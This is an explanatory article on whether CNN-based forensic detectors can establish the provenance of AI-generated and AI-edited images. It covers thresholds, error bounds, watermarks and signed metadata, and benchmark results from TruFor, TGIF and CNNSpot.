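# Can CNN-based image forensics verify the provenance of AI-generated images?

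## What a forensic detector measures and what provenance requires

Image forensics examines digital images for evidence of whether a camera recorded the scene, whether somebody altered the picture afterwards, or whether software generated it. A forensic detector is a classifier that does this from the image's pixels, without relying on any mark or record that the maker added. For years most forensic detectors were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over an image, layer by layer, to compute the features used for classification. Forensic detectors are now also used to identify the output of generators, the models and products that make or edit images. Until about 2021 the dominant type of generator was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Diffusion models, which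 make an image by removing noise step by step, have since taken over much of that role.

Provenance is broader than what a forensic detector measures. It covers who or what made a file, with which tool, and what happened to it later. Proposals to use forensic detectors to check provenance mainly concern images without a watermark or signed record, where the pixels are the only evidence.

Human viewers are a poor substitute. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, found that 62% of answers were correct in an online quiz with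 about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 people. The two studies used different images, so comparing their figures does not show a trend, but neither figure is high enough to support a decision about a single disputed image.

### From pixels to a verdict

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer of a CNN is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called the feature map. For example, a filter with weight 1 in the centre, −1 immediately to the right and 0 elsewhere gives zero over an even patch of sky and a large number at a sharp vertical edge. Over sensor noise it gives small irregular values, and a generator may fail to reproduce this irregularity.

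The weights start out random. Training runs through many images labeled "real" or "fake", changing the weights a little each time to reduce the error. Each layer holds many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting feature maps, so later features combine evidence from larger areas of the image. At the end, the network typically averages each feature map down to one number and takes a weighted sum of these numbers. Through training, the network learns to use whatever features separate the real images from the fake ones, which may be traces of synthesis or accidental differences in how people collected the two sets.

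The weighted sum, known as the logit, can take any value. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a logit z, maps it to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. The detector flags an image as fake if its score is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* that a well-trained detector's logit is the logarithm of the odds that an image is fake, given its pixels, *under the training distribution*. A score of 0.9 therefore estimates that 90% of similar images would be fake in a collection like the training set. The estimate applies to an image from elsewhere only to the extent that the image's possible sources resemble those in the training data. If those sources include a new generator, the fakes no longer resemble the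 ones used in training.

### Error rates, rankings and the misplaced threshold

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of fakes it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of images outside the target class, such as real photographs, that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also causes more false alarms. The probability that a flagged image is fake depends on both rates and on how common fakes are. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fakes, or (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate)/2. A detector that calls every image real has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

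Average precision (AP) does not require a threshold and depends only on the order of the test images when ranked from highest score to lowest. At each point in the ranking, recall is the share of all fakes that have already appeared, and precision is the share of images so far that are fakes. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) defines AP as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also depends only on the order of the images. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, with ties counting half.

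An invented example shows how far order and verdict can come apart. Suppose a detector has learned from one generator and now meets another:

| Images | Scores | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five photographs | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Five fakes from the training generator | 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 | 5 | 5 |
| Five fakes from the new generator | 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.37, 0.46 | 0 | 5 |

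In a test on the photographs and the new generator's images, the detector scores every fake above every photograph. Precision stays at 100% through the last fake, so AP is 100%. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses all five fakes and gets only the photographs right, so its accuracy is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises accuracy to 100% without changing the network's weights.

Yang and colleagues found similar cases in practice. They took detectors trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, tested them on images from GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model, and changed only the threshold. The accuracy of RINE, a detector from 2024, rose from 53.2% to 97.3%, and that of LNP, from 2022, rose from 50.1% to 85.7%. But CNNSpot, a CNN detector from 2020, had an accuracy of 50.1% on images from the diffusion model ADM, and the best threshold the same method could find raised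 it only to 54.4%, because its scores barely separated fakes from photographs. A reader therefore cannot tell from an accuracy near 50% alone whether the threshold is badly placed or the scores barely separate the two classes.

The remedy also requires sample images. By default, Yang and colleagues fitted each threshold on 100 images sampled from the test data, but somebody with one file of unknown origin has no such sample, and a threshold calibrated for another generator may be badly off. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3 to compute one score for each of 3,000 images from Reddit, then applied thresholds calibrated for five different generator configurations to the same scores. The threshold for Stable Diffusion 2.1 left 1,116 images above the line, while those for the four newer configurations left between 55 and 79.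 Adding a small adaptation for realism to FLUX.1 cut its count from 79 to 55. The origin of the Reddit images was unknown, so the counts measure sensitivity to the threshold and give no error rate.

Published accuracies differ in how the threshold was set. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) chose the value with the best balanced accuracy on validation data and locked it before testing on other sources, which is roughly the position of a user. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* chose the value that best separated the test images, and for that reason did not treat accuracy as a primary measure. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with images from 42 generators, relies mainly on AUC to avoid committing to any threshold. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but a high AUC does not guarantee that the verdicts a user sees will be right.

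### A limit on every detector

Some errors would remain even with ideal training and an ideal threshold. Treat real images as draws from one probability distribution and generated images as draws from another. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no image can come from both. Now, a detector with a fixed threshold marks out one particular set, the images it would flag. A generated image falls into that set with a probability equal to the true positive rate, and a real image with a probability equal to the false positive rate. The gap between these two cannot be larger than the largest gap for any set, hence:

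true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies this bound to real and generated images. At a distance of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of photographs can catch at most 11% of fakes. At a distance of 0.9, the limit is 91%. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the matching bound on error for AI-written text, and the mathematics is the same for images. The best possible rule assigns each item to the source more likely to produce it, and is wrong whenever the item came from the less likely source. If both sources are equally common, any classifier's average error is at least (1 − distance)/2, or 45% for a distance of 0.1, because the item does not contain the information needed to do better.

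Researchers disagree about whether this makes detection hopeless in the long run. The pessimistic argument, which *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews for text, is that better models push the distance towards zero and so lower every measure of detection. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* counters with a "Likelihood-Gap Hypothesis", under which the distance stays above some positive amount. This is an assumption about generators and does not follow from the bound. It is somewhat plausible for images, because a file can hold millions of pixel values, and a generator would have to match the joint statistics of all of them, down to sensor noise, for the distance to vanish. Fooling a viewer takes far less, so the 54% figure from the Epoch AI analysis is little evidence of how small the distance is.

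Even a small distance can be useful when there are many images to test. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible verdict on one image is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, but the combined evidence from several hundred independent images known to share one source can be strong. This helps with an account that posts constantly, but not with a single contested photograph.

There is also no single distance between real and generated images. Schnell points out that neither human nor machine writing has a single fixed distribution, and the same is true of images. Phone snapshots differ from scanned paintings, and each generator's output varies with its version and settings. A large distance between one pair of sources doesn't guarantee a large distance between another. Compressing or resizing real and generated images in the same way can reduce the distance but never increase it.

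Changing the evidence can widen it. Schnell describes a watermark as deliberately altering the distribution of generated items, and a signed record as adding to what the examiner observes.

### Three questions and four kinds of evidence

"Where does this image come from?" can mean several things. One is whether the image is synthetic or edited, which a detector with two outputs, real and fake, estimates. Another is which generator made it. This task, called attribution, needs a classifier with an output for each candidate generator, and it relies on statistical differences between the candidates' images. *MetaSeal* (2025) says these classifiers are effective at distinguishing models but offer no verifiable proof. A classifier with ten candidates and no "none of these" option will also assign an eleventh generator's images to one of the ten.

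The third question concerns the image's full history. *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) distinguishes finding an image's source from provenance analysis, which must find all the variants of an image and determine how they are related. Suppose a photographer takes a picture, an AI tool replaces the sky, a newspaper crops the result and a reader posts a screenshot. Neither "synthetic" nor "real" describes the screenshot well. Schnell makes the corresponding point about text, that a binary label comes from a rule somebody applied to a complicated history, and a classifier can predict the label very accurately even if the rule has little to do with what the classifier's user wants to know.

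The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) defines three other kinds of evidence that compete with forensic detectors or supplement them. *Signed metadata* is a cryptographically signed record of origin and edits attached to the file, usually in the C2PA format known as Content Credentials. If someone tampers with the record, the signature no longer validates. A *watermark* here is an imperceptible signal that the generator puts into the pixels for a matching detector to find later. According to *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), it usually carries only an identifier, with the details stored in an outside database. *Fingerprint lookup* computes a short code, or hash, from the image and searches a database for the same or a similar code. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) and much of the forensic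 literature also use "fingerprint" for the noise patterns and other traces in the content itself that a forensic detector looks for.

| Method | Synthetic or edited? | Which generator? | What history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic detector | A statistical estimate | An estimate among the generators in its training data | At most, traces of some kinds of editing |
| Watermark | Yes, if the generator embeds one | The generator or provider to which the mark belongs | Only through a record that the mark points to |
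| Signed metadata | If the signer recorded it | If the signer recorded it | The steps that signing tools recorded |
| Fingerprint lookup | If the matching entry says so | If the matching entry says so | A link to a stored version, plus whatever its entry holds |

The methods differ most in what a negative result means. A forensic detector labels an image "real" when its score falls below the threshold, and the invented scores in the table above illustrate how this can happen to a fake from an unfamiliar generator. A failed watermark search means that the particular mark is absent or too damaged to read, but the image may still come from a generator that embeds another mark or none. A failed database lookup shows only that the database holds no sufficiently similar image.

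Missing metadata is even weaker evidence, since anyone can strip the record before posting a file. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter such removal, an examiner would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, which would require all content, real and synthetic, to carry one. Young and colleagues stress that even a valid record does not prove the content true, and that trust in the record depends on trust in its signer.

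## Detecting edits to photographs, from splicing to AI inpainting

Researchers have looked for edits in photographs since at least 2004, well before AI image generators were common. A forger can paste in part of another picture (splicing), copy a region within the same picture, or remove an object and fill the gap. The altered region usually has a different processing history from its surroundings, and many forensic methods search for that difference. Some methods only detect whether a photograph contains an edit, while others also mark the edited pixels, which is called localisation.

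### A filter that suppresses the scene

An ordinary CNN tends to learn what a picture shows, because objects and lighting affect pixel values far more than traces of editing do. Bayar and Stamm (2016), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Universal Image Manipulation Detection*, redesigned the first layer to prevent this. Each filter in this layer has a weight of −1 at its centre, and the other weights must sum to 1. The network learns those other weights, and the training procedure restores both conditions after every step, as *MVSS-Net* (2021) describes.

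The weighted sum of the neighbours is a prediction of the centre pixel. Adding the centre pixel with a weight of −1 leaves the error of that prediction. The original filters were five by five, according to *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (2018), but a three-by-three filter on one colour channel works the same way. The filter below predicts the centre from the average of the pixels above, below, left and right:

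| | Filter weights | Smooth patch | Same patch, centre raised by 3 | Sharp edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, ¼, 0 | 100, 102, 104 | 100, 102, 104 | 100, 100, 200 |
| Middle row | ¼, −1, ¼ | 101, 103, 105 | 101, 106, 105 | 100, 100, 200 |
| Bottom row | 0, ¼, 0 | 102, 104, 106 | 102, 104, 106 | 100, 100, 200 |
| Predicted centre | | 103 | 103 | 125 |
| Output | | 0 | −3 | 25 |

The smooth patch gets brighter towards the lower right, as a wall or a sky might, and the filter removes it completely. Adding 50 to every pixel would not change the output, because the weights sum to 0. A deviation of 3 levels, too small for a viewer to notice, is all that remains after filtering. A sharp edge in the scene still produces a large output, as the last column shows, so the suppression is imperfect.

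Editing changes the pattern of these errors. Suppose a program doubles the width of an image by inserting the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels between them. A row of 100, 108, 104 becomes 100, 104, 108, 106, 104. Predicting each pixel from the average of its left and right neighbours then gives an error of 0 at both inserted pixels and −3 at the 108 between them. This regular alternation is very unlikely in an untouched photograph, and later layers can learn to recognise it.

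Bayar and Stamm reported an average accuracy of 99.10% across several kinds of editing. *Universal Image Manipulation Detection using Deep Siamese Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) lists these as Gaussian blurring, median filtering, added noise and resampling. In a longer version of the work, *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Bayar and Stamm raised the best accuracy to 99.97% and found that the network still worked when the training and test photographs came from different camera models.

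These figures measure how accurately known processing operations are recognized. People often blur and resize photographs for innocent reasons, so detecting these operations does not show that anyone changed what the picture depicts. Later researchers therefore put the constrained layer at the front of networks that mark edited regions, including *Constrained R-CNN* (2019) and *MVSS-Net*.

### Noiseprint: the camera model's pattern

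Another approach uses traces of the camera's own processing. Before saving a photograph, a camera interpolates colours, adjusts brightness and usually compresses the result. The details differ between camera models, so each model leaves a faint, distinctive pattern. *Noiseprint* (Cozzolino and Verdoliva, 2018) trained a CNN to extract this pattern as a noise-like image, the noiseprint, of the same size as the photograph.

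In *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Cozzolino and Verdoliva trained a network on pairs of small patches from 125 cameras of 70 models, because nobody has a clean copy of a camera model's pattern to use as a training target. Training made the network's outputs for two patches more similar if the patches came from the same model and the same position in the frame, and less similar otherwise. Position matters because JPEG compression, for example, works on a grid of eight-by-eight-pixel blocks, and a region a forger has moved may no longer line up with the grid around it.

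The loss function turns distances between outputs into probabilities. Let d(i, j) be the squared distance between the outputs for patches i and j. Then:

p(j | i) = e^−d(i, j) / (sum of e^−d(i, k) over all other patches k)

The loss for patch i is −log of the total probability assigned to its matching patches. With one matching patch at a distance of 1 and one non-matching patch at a distance of 3, the matching patch gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both were equally far away, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The labels depend only on the camera and the position, so training required no forged images.

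A second algorithm finds edits by fitting two statistical models to the noiseprint, one for the dominant pattern and one for deviations from it. It maps the deviating pixels and needs no information about the camera.

Localisation studies commonly score such maps by F1, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of edited pixels the method marked, FP the number of untouched pixels it marked and FN the number of edited pixels it missed. If a forger alters 1,000 pixels and the method marks 1,000, 800 of them correctly, F1 is 0.8. On nine datasets not used in training, Noiseprint had an average F1 of 0.444, the best of 15 methods. Its scores ranged from 0.780 on a set with large spliced regions and uncompressed images to 0.322 on automatic face swaps. These scores are on the high side because Cozzolino and Verdoliva used the best threshold for each image and left out pixels near the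 boundary of the edit.

The algorithm can fail when strong textures leak into the noiseprint, much as the edge leaked through the filter above, because it misidentifies them as a foreign pattern. It can also fail on very small images because they contain too little data.

Cozzolino and Verdoliva also used noiseprints to identify cameras. In a test with three camera models and two devices of each, their method identified the right model for all 300 test crops, compared with 77% for a method based on PRNU, the pattern that manufacturing flaws leave in an individual sensor. PRNU was better at identifying the individual device, with 70% accuracy compared with 62%. Both methods needed reference photographs from the candidate cameras, and a test with three models is weak evidence of how well they would work on a photograph that could have come from any phone.

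### TruFor: a map, a score and a measure of doubt

Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) extended the idea in *TruFor*. They trained an improved extractor, Noiseprint++, on 24,757 photographs from 1,475 camera models. During training, they applied up to 512 combinations of resizing, compression and brightness or contrast changes, and treated two patches as a match only if they also shared the same editing history. The extracted pattern therefore carries traces of processing done after the photograph left the camera. The extractor is a CNN, but TruFor then feeds the pattern and the colour image into a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. The transformer can therefore use visible clues as well as noise.

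TruFor outputs an anomaly map, a confidence map and an integrity score for the whole image. The anomaly map estimates how likely each pixel is to have been altered, and the confidence map estimates whether the anomaly map is right at that pixel. During training, the confidence target is the anomaly value for an altered pixel and 1 minus that value for an untouched one. An untouched pixel in a strangely textured area with an anomaly value of 0.9 therefore has a confidence target of 0.1. TruFor calculates the integrity score from both maps, giving less weight to anomalies in areas of low confidence.

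Guillaro and colleagues tested TruFor on eight datasets they had not used for training. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, its average F1 was 0.696. The next best method, CAT-Net, which detects inconsistent traces of JPEG compression, scored 0.601, and the original Noiseprint scored 0.329. Constrained R-CNN and MVSS-Net scored 0.366 and 0.430, far below the near-perfect accuracy that Bayar and Stamm had reported for recognising individual operations. TruFor's own F1 ranged from 0.399 to 0.930 across datasets, and sending the images through Facebook or WhatsApp lowered it.

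On the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains any edit, TruFor's balanced accuracy averaged 78.1% across seven of the datasets, compared with 64.9% for CAT-Net. Despite this clear improvement, TruFor would be difficult to use for screening. If it wrongly flagged 22% of untouched photographs and missed 22% of edited ones, and one photograph in 100 contained an edit, then among 10,000 photographs it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 2,178. Guillaro and colleagues similarly note that earlier detectors' false alarms can far outnumber the forgeries they find.

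They also state that TruFor cannot detect fully generated images. It searches for a region that differs from the rest, and an image from a single generator may not have such a region.

### Pasted patches and regenerated photographs

To inpaint a photograph with a diffusion model, a user masks an area and describes what should appear there. In the most common models, a network called an encoder first compresses the whole photograph into a smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion process fills in the masked part of that grid, and a decoder turns the entire grid back into pixels. The area outside the mask looks unchanged, but the decoder has regenerated every pixel and lost much of the fine camera noise.

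The software can then either save the decoder's output as it is, which gives a fully regenerated image, or paste only the masked area of that output into the original photograph. The visible edit is nearly the same in both cases. The pasted version keeps the original camera noise everywhere except in the patch. In the regenerated version, the whole image has been through the decoder, so most of this difference between the patch and its surroundings is gone.

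Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) built the *TGIF* dataset to measure the difference. They took 3,124 photographs and replaced an object in each with a generated object of the same kind, such as a real cat with a generated cat. They used Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL and Adobe Firefly, with two masks and three variations per photograph, producing about 75,000 edited images. For Stable Diffusion 2, they saved both a pasted and a regenerated version of each edit. TruFor had an F1 of 0.83 on the pasted versions and 0.19 on the regenerated ones. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.04.

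Mareen and colleagues also tested twelve detectors that judge a whole image as real or synthetic, and these had the opposite problem. Six could separate the regenerated images from real photographs reasonably well, with an AUC above 0.8, but none could detect the pasted patches, even though those patches were synthetic.

A larger successor followed in 2026. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, added three versions of the newer generator FLUX.1, for a total of 271,788 edited images. They also added rectangular masks at random positions, because a method that has only met replaced objects might learn to mark any prominent object. These are the average F1 scores of the three strongest localisation methods, including MMFusion, which combines several forensic clues:

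| Method | Pasted, object masks | Pasted, random masks | Regenerated, object masks | Regenerated, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MMFusion, after further training on regenerated images | not tested | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The last row shows that regeneration does not erase all evidence of where the edit was. But the extra training used the same generators as the test. Scores were much lower when Mareen and colleagues trained on one generator's images and tested on another's. Models trained only on object masks also learned the shortcut that the random masks were meant to expose. In one example, the edit had altered a sign in the background, but the retrained TruFor marked an untouched tennis racket.

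After the extra training, TruFor had an F1 of 0.87 on regenerated images from the fastest version of FLUX.1, but only 0.49 on those from the older Stable Diffusion 2. This difference remains unexplained. Mareen and colleagues checked whether image quality could account for it and found no clear relationship.

FLUX.1 was harder for whole-image detectors. Of 17 detectors, 11 had an AUC above 0.8 on regenerated images from Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL, but only four of those stayed above 0.8 on all the FLUX.1 images. The AUC of B-Free, a detector from 2025, fell from 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 2 to between 0.77 and 0.88 on FLUX.1. PatchCraft held up best, with an average of 0.95, even though its training images came from a GAN.

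A forger can also make a pasted edit resemble a regenerated one. Mareen and colleagues enlarged images with Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI tool for increasing resolution, and then shrank them to their original size. On pasted edits, TruFor's F1 dropped from 0.78 to about 0.22, and CAT-Net's from 0.87 to 0.07 with fourfold enlargement. Enlarging and shrinking with ordinary interpolation did much less damage. Many people use such AI tools to sharpen photographs, so the traces of an edit can disappear without any intention to deceive.

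### What a "synthetic" verdict responds to

The TGIF results leave open why whole-image detectors catch regenerated edits. They might recognise the generated object, or they might react to the decoder's effect on everything around it. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, separated the two explanations. They assembled 30,000 sets of three images: a real photograph, the same photograph after ordinary inpainting, and a third version with the generated patch inside the mask and the original pixels everywhere else. They also made further combinations to isolate each factor. The detector Corvi2023, from 2023, flagged them as fake at these rates:

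| Inside the mask | Outside the mask | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | Original pixels | 1% |
| Original content, re-encoded | Original content, re-encoded | 91% |
| Original pixels | Re-encoded | 88% |
| Generated content | Re-encoded | 89% |
| Generated content | Original pixels | 11% |

The second row shows real photographs that went through the encoder and decoder without any edit. Corvi2023 flagged these slightly more often than photographs with generated content. In the last row, the generated patch remains, but the detector missed it in almost nine cases out of ten. Corvi2023 was therefore responding mainly to the re-encoding. The encoder and decoder alone accounted for about 97% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum.

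Other detectors showed the effect too. The commercial services Hive and Sightengine had accuracies of 91.4% and 92.6% on real photographs and ordinary inpainting. These fell to 54.8% and 55.5%, close to guessing, when Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original surroundings. B-Free did better, with 81.1%, but its accuracy was only 56% on edits that covered at most a fifth of the image. Such edits made up 76% of the benchmark.

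Nebioglu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. They measure the gap between real and edited images by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence is the sum of one term for the surroundings and another for the patch given its surroundings. Restoring the original surroundings reduces the first term to 0 but may increase the second, because a generated patch can fit badly into the original noise. The total falls only if the first term was larger than the increase in the second, which was true in their data for masks covering up to about 80% of the image. Like a smaller total variation distance, a smaller divergence only lowers the upper limit on accuracy, so the measured drop is stronger evidence.

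Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether detectors could learn to recognise the patch itself by training several networks on images with restored surroundings. The best reached an accuracy of 75.3%. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary inpainted images and those with restored surroundings gave a more balanced detector, but its accuracy was 58.6% on restored images from an inpainting model outside its training data. In a study with 153 participants, people recognised 63.8% of ordinary inpainted images and 56.2% of those with restored surroundings.

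Producing these difficult images takes no special skill. Photoshop's Generative Fill pastes its output into the original photograph, and widely used open-source tools have a setting that does the same. The detector's result can therefore depend on a software option that the person editing the photograph may never have noticed.

### Why "made with AI" has no single answer

A press photograph of a crowd could exist in three versions. In the first, an AI tool has re-encoded the photograph to sharpen it and changed nothing that a viewer would notice. In the second, a generator has replaced the slogan on a banner, and the software has pasted the new banner into the original. The third has the same new banner, but the software saved the whole regenerated image instead of pasting the banner into the original. Only the second and third versions are misleading, but an AI model rendered every pixel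 of the first and third and perhaps 4% of the second, which is about the median edit size in the benchmark by Nebioglu and colleagues.

A detector like Corvi2023 would probably flag the first and third versions and pass the second. Those results would be right for all three if the question is whether an AI model rendered most of the pixels, but wrong for the first two if the question is whether AI changed what the photograph shows. The detector gives only one score, so a reader who sees "94% AI-generated" cannot tell which question it applies to. Commercial tools also disagree with one another about lightly and heavily edited photographs.

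Also running a localisation method would help with the second version. TruFor or CAT-Net has a good chance of finding the banner if the file has not been compressed again, but this would show only that the banner's pixels have a different history from the rest. A forger could have cut the banner from another photograph without using AI. For the third version, the whole-image detector may give a high score while the localisation method finds nothing, and a fully synthetic picture can produce the same results.

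Newer editing tools make even the location of an edit hard to define. *ManipShield* (2025) describes editors such as GPT-Image, FLUX-Kontext and NanoBanana, which follow a written instruction and edit the image as a whole. According to *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), such editors often change areas the user wanted to keep, because they have no explicit step for deciding where to edit. Somebody who asks for a new banner may also get slightly different faces in the crowd. The instruction then doesn't fully describe the edit, and there is no mask for checking a localisation method's output. Comparing the result with the original photograph would reveal the altered faces, but a forensic detector has only the edited file.

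## The 2020 detector trained on one GAN and tested on ten others

Before 2020, detectors of generated images usually did badly on generators absent from their training data. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies that reported this, including one in which classifiers often did little better than chance on a new generator. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on fakes from a single GAN and found that it could also detect images from most of ten other generators. Their paper became the main early evidence that a forensic detector can generalise. Later studies usually call the detector CNNSpot.

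### One generator for training, eleven for testing

All the training fakes came from ProGAN, a GAN from 2018. Wang and colleagues used 20 ProGAN models, each trained on photographs of one category of object or scene, such as cats or horses. For each category they took 18,000 generated images and 18,000 of the real photographs, for a total of 720,000 images. Their classifier was ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, which they trained further to tell real images from fake ones.

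Wang and colleagues deliberately trained their detector on images from a single generator. A detector's users do not know which generators will have produced the images they check, and training on several would have made the test easier.

The test dataset, ForenSynths, contained images from 11 models. The detector had been trained on one of them, ProGAN, so the other ten were cross-generator tests. The real images for each model came from that model's own training set and were cropped and resized in the same way as the fakes. This made it harder for the detector to succeed by noticing differences in preparation. Two of the test sets held 12,800 images each, but those for SITD and SAN, which improve existing photographs, held only 360 and 440.

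Wang and colleagues also varied the augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. One change was a blur of random strength and the other was JPEG compression at a random quality between 30 and 100. In the heavy version, each image had a 50% chance of blurring and a separate 50% chance of compression. In the light version, both chances were 10%. The test images in the main experiment received neither change. These are the average precision (AP) scores, in per cent:

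| Test model | What it does | No augmentation | Blur only (50%) | JPEG only (50%) | Both, light | Both, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Generates objects and scenes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| StyleGAN | Generates objects and scenes | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | Generates an object of a chosen class | 72.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| CycleGAN | Converts pictures, such as horses to zebras | 84.0 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 96.8 |
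| StarGAN | Alters faces | 100 | 100 | 91.8 | 98.2 | 95.4 |
| GauGAN | Turns a layout into a scene | 67.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| CRN | Turns a layout into a street scene | 93.5 | 66.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 98.9 |
| IMLE | Turns a layout into a street scene | 90.3 | 66.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| SITD | Brightens dark photographs | 96.2 | 99.6 | 88.7 | 97.2 | 92.7 |
| SAN | Raises a photograph's resolution | 93.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
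| DeepFake | Replaces faces in videos | 98.2 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 89.0 | 66.3 |
| Mean | | 90.1 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 90.8 |

The mean includes ProGAN's score of 100. The mean over the ten models the detector wasn't trained on is 89.1 without augmentation, 91.9 with the light version and 89.8 with the heavy version. Augmentation barely changed this average but had large effects on individual models. With heavy augmentation, AP rose from 72.2 to 88.2 on BigGAN and from 67.0 to 98.1 on GauGAN, but fell from 93.6 to 63.9 on SAN and from 98.2 to 66.3 on DeepFake.

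Wang and colleagues explain the SAN result by pointing out that SAN raises the resolution of a real photograph and adds only fine detail, so a detector can identify its output only from that detail. Training on blurred images teaches the detector to rely less on it. DeepFake was an unusual case because its makers blend the generated face into a real frame, and Wang and colleagues were surprised that the detector without augmentation did so well on it. Nobody could fully explain the gains on the other models. When Frank and Holz (2021) asked about them for their reproduction, *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang and colleagues agreed that it was hard to give an exact reason why augmentation helps.

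With heavy augmentation, mean AP also rose with the number of training categories, from 81.3 with two to 85.4 with four, 87.9 with eight and 91.4 with 16, then fell slightly to 90.8 with all 20. But each category added 36,000 images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

Wang and colleagues also tested the detectors on blurred, compressed and resized versions of the test images. The detectors trained with augmentation were much more robust to these changes than the one trained without it, which is a practical reason to use augmentation even where it doesn't improve performance on clean images.

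### How upsampling copies a spectrum

All 11 models in ForenSynths build an image by alternating between upsampling, which enlarges a grid of numbers, and applying learned filters to the result. Wang and colleagues suggested that such generators share systematic flaws. Several studies from about the same time looked for these flaws in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the picture to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels.

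Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, prove the main result for a single row of samples. For a row x(0), …, x(N − 1), the discrete Fourier transform gives a number for each wave that completes k cycles across the row:

X(k) = sum over n of x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

The size of X(k) is the strength of the wave. For example, the row 4, 6, 8, 6 has a strength of 24 at zero cycles, which is the sum of the samples, and 4 at one cycle, because it rises and falls once.

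A common way to double the length of a row is to insert a zero after every sample and then apply a filter that fills the gaps. After the first step, the original samples sit at the even positions 2n of a row with 2N samples. The transform becomes:

X′(k) = sum over n of x(n) · e^(−2πik(2n)/(2N)) = X(k)

Adding N to k multiplies each term by e^(−2πin), which is 1 for every whole number n. So X′(k + N) is also X(k), and the new spectrum contains the old one twice. The second copy lies among rapid waves that were not in the original row, and the filter is meant to remove it.

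The table below shows how well different filters do this. It treats the row as a loop, so the last and first samples are neighbours, and it omits the higher values of k because they mirror the ones shown.

| Row | Samples | 0 cycles | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 6, 8, 6 | 24 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Zeros inserted | 4, 0, 6, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
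| Ideal filter | 4, 4.6, 6, 7.4, 8, 7.4, 6, 4.6 | 48 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each sample repeated | 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 6, 6 | 48 | 7.4 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Gap = 0.5 × sum of neighbours | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 48 | 6.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
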